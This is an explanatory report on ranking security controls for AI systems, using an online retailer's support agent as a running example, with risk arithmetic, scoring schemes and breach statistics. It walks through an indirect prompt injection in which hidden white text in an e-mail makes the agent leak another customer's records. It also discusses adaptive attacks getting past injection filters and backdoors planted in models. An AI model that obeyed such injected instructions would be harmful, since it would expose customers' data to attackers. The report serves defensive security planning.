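# How to prioritise security controls for AI systems

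## AI deployments, their controls and the five ranking criteria

A security control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the likelihood or harm of an attack. The best-known catalogue of controls comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) covers safeguards for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. These include technical measures such as encryption, plans for responding to a break-in, and management routines such as risk assessments. The catalogue is arranged alphabetically, starting with access control, so its order doesn't indicate which controls to implement first.

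NIST SP 800-53 is also very large. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 1,000 detailed controls in 20 families. A vendor's count, ComplianceForge's *How many controls are in NIST 800-53 R5?* (2025), gives 1,189, presumably because the two sources differ on what counts as a separate control. NIST added a few more in August 2025. Official starter sets, or baselines, cover systems of low, moderate and high impact, but even the low baseline has 149 entries in myctrl.tools' listing, *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. No security team puts 149 measures in place at once. With a limited budget, a small staff and a launch date, it has to rank them, even if nobody writes the ranking down.

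Schneier (2024), in *Roger Grimes on Prioritizing Cybersecurity Advice*, discussed the complaint that guidelines contain hundreds of recommendations. One reader replied that priorities depend heavily on context and change over time, so a single ranking for many organisations may be impossible. This is a good reason to rank by criteria, since two organisations can apply the same criterion to a control and reasonably reach different answers.

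Catalogues written for AI do not make the choice much easier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an AI Controls Matrix with 243 clauses. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* rates SP 800-53's coverage as full or substantial for 198 of them. That is one site's judgement, but NIST staff hold a similar view. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software. NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections from the catalogue for a particular use, to address the specific risks of different types of AI use alongside an organisation's existing controls. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, as the project has been called since October 2026, the overlays are still in development.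 AI seems to have changed the list of controls rather little, but it changes their order of priority because of how AI systems are put together.

### The parts that an attacker can reach

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as e-mail, databases or payment functions. For example, a support agent at an online retailer reads each e-mail that customers send to the support address, searches internal documents for the relevant policy, queries customer records, sends a reply and, where the policy allows, issues a refund. It does all of this through one service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Because the agent serves every customer, the account can read any customer's record and refund any order.

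The model is the obvious concern because an attacker who tampers with it during training, or swaps it afterwards, can plant behaviour that surfaces only later. The retailer has few ways to check for this. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, notes that most organisations acquire a model that somebody else trained and have little or no way to determine the risks of running it.

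The prompt contains the retailer's standing instructions and any text the application adds for the case at hand. Attackers try to read the prompt as well as override it, which is why *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* recommends limiting the sensitive content in prompts. Some of the added text comes from the retrieval store, the collection of documents that the system searches, so anyone who can edit a document there can add text to the prompt. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* ranks this flow of data from the store to the model among the attack surfaces with the most leverage.

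Tools turn the model's output into actions, and the agent's identity and credentials determine which actions are possible. RAND warns of internal tools that accept any command the model generates, shared credentials, overly broad permissions and missing audit trails. It also claims, without giving figures, that most real-world failures begin in the "glue code" that connects the parts rather than in the model.

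The supply chain is everything the retailer did not build, including the model, the software libraries and any add-ons for the agent. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), the security firm Koi.ai examined ClawHub, an open marketplace of "skills" that users download to extend their agents, and found that 824 of about 10,700 skills, roughly one in thirteen, were harmful or unauthorised. These skills opened backdoors that gave their makers access to everything the agent could reach. The damage from a bad add-on therefore depended partly on how much access the user had given the agent, which was a separate decision from which add-ons to install.

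### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has put in its input. The attacker can type the instructions to the model (direct injection) or place them in something the system will read, such as a web page or an e-mail (indirect injection).

An attacker could use an e-mail to make the support agent leak customer data. The e-mail complains about a late parcel, but below the complaint it has two lines of white text on a white background, which tell the agent to look up a certain customer and send that customer's address and order history to a given mailbox. The application combines the retailer's instructions, the returns policy and the e-mail into one text and passes it to the model. If the model treats the hidden lines as part of its task, it calls the record query and then the e-mail tool. Both calls succeed because the service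 account has permission to make them, so the attacker needs neither a password nor a conventional software bug.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the typed text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark the data, or train the model to prefer instructions from one place, but neither method creates that boundary. He thinks it very possible that nobody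 will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

Recent tests mostly support him, at least on filters. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports trials of ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence they face. One of these defences, PIGuard, is a classifier built to spot injected text. With GPT-4o-mini, now an old and small model, it stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28% succeeded when the attacks could adapt. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested whether two versions of the Prompt Guard classifier could distinguish between paired e-mails that differ in a single clause, in which one version falsely claims an authority that the other does not. Both e-mails read like ordinary business messages, without a phrase such as "ignore all instructions" to detect. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

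The other line of defence is to train the model itself to obey only the trusted prompt. Researchers are still working on this, and it might well get much better. But *SecPO* (2026), which takes this approach, excludes cases where the model should follow instructions in the data because they fit the user's task. That exclusion matters greatly for the support agent, because the customer's e-mail is untrusted data and also contains the request the agent is meant to handle ("please refund my order"). A model that ignored every instruction in its data would be safe but could not do this job. The usual threat model doesn't fit the support agent well either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the primary user's direct input as trustworthy and e-mail as untrusted, but the support agent's users are customers who reach it by e-mail.

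A filter cannot stop prompt injection as parameterised queries stop SQL injection, so the retailer should not rely on one to make broad access safe for the agent. David C recommends putting more of the design effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. For the retailer, that might be a fixed ceiling on refunds, or a record query that returns only the record of the customer who wrote. *AutoDojo* gives this approach some experimental support, since several system-level defences still gave protection against adaptive attacks. Filters and better training are still worth having because they make attacks rarer and more laborious, but the system's security should not depend mainly on them.

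Such a limit applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs. The principle is much older than language models, and the NIST control, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, already covers processes that act on behalf of users, as agents do. David C relays a version for language models from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The support agent breaks this rule every time it opens a message. To comply, the retailer would have to limit the agent to what the customer who sent the message is allowed to do, such as seeing their own orders after an identity check.

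Least privilege also helps when there is no attacker. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide from a community of software-security specialists, groups it with human oversight as a way to limit unwanted behaviour, whether caused by a mistake or by manipulation. But NIST includes least privilege only in its moderate and high baselines. A retailer that judged its support desk a low-impact system and worked through all 149 entries of the low baseline would not find it there.

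### Ranking risks is not ranking controls

The natural first step is to list what could go wrong, worst first. NIST quotes Ron Ross, who co-wrote SP 800-53, giving similar advice: assess the risks, see where safeguards are missing, and only then consult the control catalogue. The OWASP AI Exchange also starts with risk analysis. But there is no simple way to turn a ranked list of risks into a ranked list of controls.

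One risk may need several controls. For example, Pillitteri and Vassilev give an open-ended list of eleven candidate controls for model poisoning (the deliberate corruption of a model), including least privilege, system monitoring, integrity checks and supply-chain controls. A control may also address several risks. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends backups that nobody can alter as a way to lower the risk of data poisoning, skewed models and misconfiguration.

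A team that funds every available control for its top risk may therefore fund eleven before it considers the second risk. Stopping at one control per risk is the opposite mistake. Both approaches tend to undervalue controls that reduce many risks a little. For example, narrowing the support agent's service account limits the harm from an injected e-mail, a stolen credential, a malicious add-on or a model error. It might not be the strongest control against any of these, but it could still be the best one to implement first.

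The value of a control also depends on which controls are already in place. For example, an injection filter prevents less harm once a person has to approve every large refund. Pillitteri and Vassilev therefore follow their list of candidate controls with a gap analysis, which compares the list with the controls the organisation already runs.

### The five criteria

Five criteria can turn a list of candidate controls into an order. Each of them asks something different about the same control.

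- Critical risk: how far does the control lower a risk whose likelihood and harm together exceed what the organisation will tolerate?
- High-value assets: does the control protect the crown jewels, the few assets whose theft, corruption or loss would do the organisation the most harm?
- Attack paths: how many of the step-by-step routes from an entry point to a target does the control cut?
- Contained damage: if an attacker compromises one component anyway, how much does the control shrink the blast radius, which is everything that the attacker can then reach or damage?
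- Other controls: which further controls need this one in order to work, as monitoring needs an inventory of the systems to monitor?

Each of the five ranking criteria has a precedent in general computer security. Risk assessment has long been the first step of NIST's method. *SAFE-AI* has an appendix of controls for "high value assets". Ee and colleagues describe a family of security frameworks that start from the attacker's techniques, including the "kill chain", which treats an attack as a series of steps. One aim of SP 800-53 is to limit the damage from successful attacks. *SAFE-AI* also uses the term "common controls" for controls that many systems share as a baseline.

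No standards body, however, appears to have published the five criteria as a set, and they are best regarded as a practitioners' synthesis, not a standard. NHIMG, a publisher that specialises in the identities of software and AI agents, recommends a similar approach. It tells organisations to inventory every AI system that can reach sensitive assets, rank each by its privileges, and tie the review to actual attack paths. It warns that hidden integrations obscure the true blast radius. Like David C, it puts short-lived credentials and runtime policy checks ahead of prompt hardening. This advice is based on experience and opinion, not measurements. Scoring schemes for ordinary IT combine several of the same factors with cost and regulation, while published AI guidance mostly ranks controls in other ways.

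No authority sets how much each criterion should count when a team sorts controls into tiers, the priority classes that determine how soon a control must be in place. The five criteria also overlap. For example, giving the support agent a narrower service account lowers a critical risk, protects customer records and shrinks the blast radius, but these are largely the same benefit. A team that added up the five scores would count it three times.

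## Rating critical risk and the harm a control removes

In its simplest form, a risk is the likelihood of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. An event with a 20% chance of happening in a given year and a cost of $400,000 carries an expected loss of $80,000 a year. The risk that remains once a control is working is the residual risk. The value of the control is the risk before it minus the residual risk, added up over every threat it affects:

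*value of a control = sum over all threats of (risk before the control − residual risk)*

Suppose the online retailer has listed three threats to its support agent and is considering two controls. One is a filter that halves the number of successful prompt injections. The other is a narrower service account, which can open only the record of the customer whose e-mail the agent is handling. All the numbers are invented.

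| Threat | Events per year | Harm per event | Risk today | Risk with filter | Risk with narrower account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected e-mail leaks customer records | 0.2 | $400,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Thief uses the account's stolen credential | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Injected e-mail obtains a refund that isn't due | 3 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
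| Total | | | $160,000 | $105,000 | $58,000 |

The filter is worth $55,000 a year and the narrower account $102,000, before subtracting what each costs. These values can't simply be added together, because once the narrower account is in place, a leak does so little harm that the filter is worth only another $19,000. A team should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining controls after each choice instead of ranking them only once.

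Whether a risk is critical depends on how much loss the retailer will tolerate. If the limit is an expected loss of $60,000 a year from any one threat, only the leak is critical, and either control would bring it under the limit. The stolen credential has a lower expected annual loss than the leak, but a single loss of $1,000,000 might close a small retailer. A team can account for this by also setting a limit on the harm from any single event.

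The sum also covers only the threats on the list, so a threat nobody thought of counts as zero. Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a post from a threat-modelling firm, warns that teams tend to prioritise whatever comes to mind first and stop looking for threats when the budget for fixes seems fully committed. It recommends asking what can go wrong first, and ranking threats only when asking what to do about them.

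### Ratings for ordinary software flaws

Few teams have their own figures for likelihood and harm, but most already receive ratings for software flaws. These ratings mostly depend on CVE, the public list that gives each known flaw an identifier.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability and how badly this would affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The current version, 4.0, scores the effect on other systems separately. OWASP, the community behind the AI Exchange, considers this especially important for agents, since a compromised agent can often reach other agents and services. The base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability.

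The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days, but not the harm that would result. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, though they may also be exploiting flaws that aren't on it.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree and doesn't produce a score. The team answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability and how it affects the team's own operations. The answers lead to one of four actions: defer the fix, schedule it with normal maintenance, do it out of cycle (sooner than normal maintenance), or do it immediately.

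Severity alone is a poor basis for deciding what to fix first. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat researchers observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed from January to August 2026. A team that worked through every high CVSS score would spend most of its time on flaws with no observed exploitation.

These ratings do suit much of the software around a model. Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of those disclosed in 2026 were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Langflow and Flowise. Attackers have exploited only a handful of these flaws. One, in LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models, let them take over the host and steal the credentials for other services. If the retailer runs LiteLLM, it can look up that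 flaw, see that attackers use it, and install the fix.

### Why prompt injection fits these ratings badly

Prompt injection is different, partly because it often has no CVE. A vendor may register one for an injection flaw in a particular product, but there is none for the general inability of language models to separate instructions from data. Google's researchers note that cloud providers also often fix flaws that AI has found without requesting an identifier. Without a CVE there is no EPSS estimate and no entry on CISA's list, so the retailer can't conclude anything from their absence. CISA also lists only flaws with a clear remedy, which prompt injection as a whole doesn't have.

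The ratings are also based on the assumption that a flaw is open until somebody patches it and closed afterwards. But an improvement to the model or filter will probably only reduce the share of hostile e-mails that the support agent obeys. An attacker whose e-mail fails can reword it and send another, so the retailer needs to know how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. EPSS instead estimates how likely it is that anyone will exploit the flaw within 30 days, and for a public mailbox someone may well do so every month.

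The harm from hidden text depends mostly on the agent that reads it. The same two lines might make a chatbot without tools give a silly answer, but make a support agent send a customer's address to a stranger. A CVSS base score is meant to describe the flaw itself, wherever it occurs, so it is poorly suited to recording that difference.

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add what CVSS leaves out. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. It starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the agent:

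*uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor*

The assessor scores each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if neither is true. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

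In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and the direct harm is small, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. The agent factors add up to 6.5, which makes the uplift 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and raises the final score to 7.1. That moves the finding from Low to High. In such cases, OWASP advises constraining the agent, for instance by giving it fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human oversight, because patching the underlying flaw would barely lower the risk. David C recommends a similar approach to prompt injection.

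AIVSS is less useful for comparing controls. Its mitigation factor has only three values, so two strong controls always get the same reduction, even if one does far more than the other. The highest possible score is 10 and Critical starts at 9, so a finding with partial mitigation scores at most 8.3 and can't be Critical. With strong mitigation it scores at most 6.7, which is Medium. But OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes measures that nobody has validated under realistic attack. Read literally, that definition would let a retailer clear every Critical finding from its list by buying an untested filter. OWASP does tell assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate otherwise, which should prevent this. It also describes the mitigation factor's floor of 0.67 as provisional, set by consensus until real data is available.

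The formula also shows little benefit from narrowing an agent when the CVSS score is already high. OWASP's example of tool misuse starts at 9.4, so the uplift can add at most 0.6. Removing all ten agent factors would only lower the score from 9.9 to 9.4, which is still Critical. To see the benefit of a narrower agent, the assessor has to redo the CVSS score as well, since an agent with fewer tools can do less damage. The threat multiplier hardly distinguishes a demonstrated attack from one in active use. OWASP's reason is that an injection is ordinary text, which anyone can copy. That is fair, but it means that AIVSS mostly measures severity and contains little information about likelihood.

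Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, writing for the security vendor Spektion, calls the scoring of agents and language models one of the hardest problems in vulnerability management, and says that methods based on CVEs were not built for it. A decision tree might suit agents better. OWASP is working with partners on an SSVC version, and CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that maintains SSVC, is a draft of one, so unfinished that its introduction is still a placeholder. It asks three questions:

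- Is there active exploitation, a public demonstration or neither?
- Is the agent a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems?
- Would a compromise be contained, significant or critical for the organisation?

The support agent is a specialist. The method for prompt injection is well known, which counts as a public demonstration. Since the agent can read every customer's record, a compromise could cause a widespread data breach, which the draft treats as critical. Together, these ratings lead to an out-of-cycle response. With the narrower account, an injected e-mail would expose only one customer's data, which counts as contained, so the response drops to scheduled. If attackers were already exploiting the agent, the narrower account would move the response from immediate to out-of-cycle.

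A filter would not change any of the three answers, because the first concerns what attackers do and the other two concern what the agent can do. More human oversight could turn the specialist into a copilot, but the response would stay the same when the impact is critical. The draft therefore favours controls that limit harm, perhaps too strongly, since a good filter has some value. It is meant for deciding how quickly to respond to a weakness, so using it to rank controls goes beyond its purpose.

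### Risk matrices

Many teams place each threat in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against harm, instead of using money or scores. The grid typically has three to five levels on each side, and a threat's cell determines its colour or number. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that these grids can rank risks too coarsely and sometimes in the wrong order.

A risk grid might define medium likelihood as 10% to 50% a year and medium harm as $100,000 to $500,000. A threat with a 12% likelihood and $120,000 of harm would then fall in the same middle cell as one with a 48% likelihood and $480,000 of harm, although the second threat's expected loss is 16 times as large.

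The grid can also rank threats in the wrong order. A threat with a likelihood of 9% and a harm of $490,000 has low likelihood and medium harm. One with a likelihood of 11% and a harm of $110,000 is medium for both, so the grid ranks it higher, even though its expected loss is $12,100 and the first threat's is $44,100. Such errors are most likely when frequent threats do little harm and rare ones do a lot, and Cox concluded that a matrix can then be worse than useless. The retailer's list roughly fits this pattern, with frequent small refund frauds and a rare but expensive stolen credential.

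Teams often number the levels from 1 to 3 and multiply them. These numbers are ordinal, so they rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them. High harm (3) is worse than medium harm (2), but not necessarily one and a half times as bad. A control that cuts a likelihood from 49% to 11% removes more than three quarters of the risk but appears to be worth nothing, because the threat stays in the medium band. A control that cuts a likelihood from 51% to 49% moves the threat down a whole level, though it removes little of the risk.

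AIVSS has a version of the same problem. Its formula adds ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the sum by a gap in CVSS scores, even though OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, tells users not to average them, and treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. The same doubt applies to any weighted sum of ratings, including the one RAND uses to rank controls.

Defenders of the matrix reply that it is useful for a first sort. A group can fill one in during an afternoon, the disagreements are often informative, and risks in opposite corners do differ. Cox himself recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind the grid, and did not call for a ban. An estimate in dollars is also still a guess if a retailer bases it on a 20% chance of an attack it has never seen.

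A risk matrix seems a reasonable way to set aside the obviously minor threats. For the rest, rough numbers are better, mainly because the team can vary them and see whether the order of the controls changes. Shostack + Friends suggest that researchers measure whether different people give the same ratings, and whether one person gives the same ratings at different times. A security team can do this on a small scale by having two people rate the threats separately. If they disagree about half of them, the exact order of the controls means very little.

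### Where the figures for a control's effect come from

In the worked example, the narrower account cut the harm of a leak by 90% and the filter halved the number of successful injections. The retailer can work out the first figure largely from the design, by counting the records the account could open before and after the change and estimating what each is worth. The second figure depends on what attackers do, so the retailer has to get it from insurance claims, breach surveys or tests.

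The best-known claims study is from 2023, before agents were common. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with its records of cyber claims. Organisations that hardened their systems, by applying secure standard settings to things such as servers and applications, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident than those that didn't. Even organisations that used multi-factor authentication everywhere were only 1.4 times less likely to have had one, though many people would have ranked that control first.

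Insurance claims are useful evidence because they record actual financial losses. But the study shows correlations, and an organisation that carefully hardens its servers probably does many other things well. The clients described their own controls, and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and risk advice. Insurers don't seem to have published a comparable study of controls for AI agents. The 2023 figures are a reason to take routine configuration work seriously, but the retailer can't use the factor of six in its own table.

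The most widely quoted figures for AI are IBM's. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of the organisations in its annual breach-cost study had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of these lacked proper access controls for AI. In the next edition, IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. Joos (2026) cites IBM's finding that 92% of affected firms had inadequate access controls.

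The 92% figure doesn't show that access controls prevent nearly all AI breaches. To judge their effect, we would also need to know what share of comparable firms without an AI incident lacked these controls. If that share were also 92%, there would be no connection between the controls and the incidents. If it were 60%, the odds of an incident would be almost eight times higher without the controls. The study can't supply a proper comparison, because all 602 organisations in the 2026 edition had suffered a data breach of some kind. The group with adequate controls must also have been tiny, since a fifth of 602 is about 120, and 8% of that is roughly ten organisations.

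The data are also self-reported. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes them as based on interviews, and someone who has just had a breach may call the controls inadequate because they failed. The Ponemon Institute ran the study, but IBM sponsored and analysed it, and IBM sells security products and consulting. The same caution applies to the study's finding that companies using AI and automation in security operations "cut" breach costs by almost $2 million on average. These companies may simply have had more money and better staff.

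IBM's data on causes may be more helpful for ranking controls. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%). Both are weaknesses around the model, which fits RAND's claim about glue code and is a reason to look at connections and accounts first. The question about causes is also simpler to answer, since a company is more likely to know how an attacker got in than which missing control would have stopped the attack.

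The harm a breach would do to a mid-sized retailer depends on the retailer's own assets. IBM's average cost of a breach, $4.99 million in 2026, is a poor guide to that harm because it comes from 602 mostly large incidents.

Tests are the main source of figures for filters and are more direct than surveys, but their results depend heavily on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from October 2025, found that published defences for language models failed once attackers adapted to them. A filter's success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore closer to an upper limit on its performance in use than to an estimate of it.

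In the retailer's example, the choice of test can change which control ranks first. The two injection threats together cost $110,000 a year, so the filter would have to stop about 93% of attacks to be worth as much as the narrower account. If the filter were PIGuard, which stopped all of AutoDojo's fixed attacks, that result would make it worth the full $110,000 and put it first. But 28% of adaptive attacks got through, and on that result it would be worth about $79,000 and come second, assuming that every attack would have succeeded without it.

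Even a 28% success rate per e-mail may understate the risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each e-mail had an independent 28% chance, five e-mails would give the attacker an 81% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The possible effect of repeated attempts is still a good reason to ask a vendor how many attempts the testers made and whether they could see the filter's responses.

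A sensible rule is to score a filter on its results against attackers who adapt to it, and to repeat the test when the model or the filter changes. If no such test exists, the team can assume a modest reduction in harm with a wide range around it, and check whether the filter would keep its place in the ranking at the lower end of that range.

### How quickly attackers now exploit flaws

Likelihood estimates also go out of date, and those for ordinary software flaws have done so quickly. Three sources measure the speed of exploitation in different ways. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* covers earlier years of that series. The other two sources, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape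 Report key takeaways* (2026), come from security vendors.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5.0 days (2025) |

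A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before a patch existed. The three figures are compatible because flaws that attackers exploit long before the patch pull a mean down sharply, whereas VulnCheck's median is the value for the middle flaw. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports from VulnCheck's data that attackers exploited about 23% of the flaws on or before the day of disclosure. Defenders therefore have no time to react to a large minority of exploited flaws, though they have months for others.

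All of these figures cover only flaws that attackers did exploit, so they don't measure the chance that a given flaw will be exploited. That chance is small, and by one measure it is falling. The Next Web reports, also from VulnCheck's data, that the share of CVEs that attackers exploit has dropped from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. The number exploited within a month of publication has stayed at about 200. Google's 0.23% is much lower than VulnCheck's share, presumably because Google counts differently and covers only flaws disclosed this year.

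The absolute number of exploited flaws is growing, though, at least in Google's data. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that it rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Most of the growth seems to come from flaws that were already public, possibly because attackers use AI to turn patches and demonstrations into working attacks. An organisation that keeps the same software now has more flaws to deal with, each somewhat less likely to be exploited, and less time to deal with the few that are.

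AI has probably also reduced the work needed to attack each additional victim. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign at the end of August in which one operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into a first victim within four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. This is a single case, retold by investors who presumably have an interest in the market for defences, but it weakens the common assumption that a small organisation is safe because nobody would bother to attack it.

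Even the period before disclosure may be getting riskier. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays an account from an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour about it. Attackers with similar tools could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch.

Meanwhile, the median time defenders take to finish installing a patch has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as relayed by The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. An older estimate might have assumed that attackers need two months and the company needs one, so a well-run patching programme left almost no exposure. With exploitation a week before the patch and installation 43 days after it, the exposure is 50 days. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines a mean and a median from different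 samples. Still, a likelihood estimated in 2023 on the older assumption is probably too low for any internet-facing system.

The correction should vary by system. According to Infosecurity Magazine, network edge devices and security appliances accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws in 2026, while Google had not yet seen attackers exploit AI infrastructure before a patch existed. Mandiant found that 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. Even perfect patching would not have prevented the other two thirds, including the 11% that began with a fraudulent phone call. None of these figures measures prompt injection, which has no patch date to count from.

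The retailer's estimate of a 5% chance that somebody steals the service account's credential most needs revision, because a flaw in a gateway such as LiteLLM is one way to steal it. If the retailer raises the estimate to 15%, the value of the narrower account rises from $102,000 to $162,000 a year, and the filter's stays at $55,000.

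## Finding the crown jewels of an AI deployment

Ranking controls by expected loss only works if the team has thought of the right threats. A team can also start from its assets and ask which losses would do the most damage. The usual method is Crown Jewels Analysis, from MITRE, the organisation behind *SAFE-AI*. MITRE analysts have used the method since the late 2000s, according to MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* (2023). Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, define a crown jewel as a component whose failure, or failure to perform as intended, can cause a mission to fail. They recommend the method for organisations with too many assets to assess one by one. The method leaves out likelihood, so it only shows where an attack would do the most damage.

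### From the mission to the assets

The analysis has four tiers. Senior managers first name the organisation's objectives, which for the online retailer might be delivering orders, keeping customers' data private and settling complaints fairly. The team then lists the tasks that achieve each objective, such as answering e-mails and issuing refunds. Next it lists the system functions those tasks need, such as looking up an order, and the assets that provide those functions, such as the order database. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)* (Fitzpatrick, 2021) describes a version for hospitals that typically has 3 to 6 objectives, 20 to 100 tasks, 25 to 125 functions and 40 to 200 assets. Managers, IT staff and the people who do the work must all contribute because, as Kertzner and colleagues point out, often nobody knows everything that depends on an asset.

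The team then scores each link by asking what happens to the upper item if the lower one fails. Fitzpatrick's default scores are:

- 95 if the upper item fails too
- 70 if it gets worse even with a workaround
- 30 if staff can manage with a workaround that they have documented and practised
- 0 if nothing happens

Managers also compare the objectives in pairs, and the method turns their answers into weights that add up to 1. Finally, software simulates the failure of each asset in turn and traces the effect up to the objectives. In an example from Kertzner and colleagues, the failure of one gateway between office computers and control equipment stops a utility from monitoring its electricity distribution, which could make the supply less safe. Fitzpatrick notes that this step can reveal rarely used assets that the mission depends on.

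The weights and the failure test can give different results. Suppose the retailer weights delivery at 0.5, privacy at 0.3 and complaints at 0.2, and scores two assets against these objectives, skipping the middle tiers. All the numbers are invented.

| Asset | Delivery (0.5) | Privacy (0.3) | Complaints (0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 70 | 30 | 70 | 58 |
| Support agent's service account | 0 | 95 | 95 | 47.5 |

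The service account is the crown jewel because only it can make an objective fail outright, even though the mail server has the higher average. Fitzpatrick warns that the weights reflect general importance and don't measure impact on their own. Her results table can therefore sort assets by impact first, then use the weights to rank the crown jewels. This approach seems right, especially since an average of ordinal scores has the same weakness as a risk matrix.

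Testing for failure suits a power grid, or a hospital facing ransomware, but it can miss theft. If an attacker copies the customer database, the original still works and no task stops. One solution is to make confidentiality part of the mission. *Question 1*, a threat-modelling guide from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, includes secure sharing of patient data among the objectives of a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes, so a leak counts as a failure. The retailer's privacy objective has the same effect. The team should still ask separately what happens if an asset becomes unavailable, if someone copies it, and if someone alters or misuses it.

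### Why model weights are a developer's chief jewel

For a developer of large models, the crown jewels are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold everything a model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model: computing power, data and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both are now old models. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Guarding the weights against theft is pointless if the developer has already published them.

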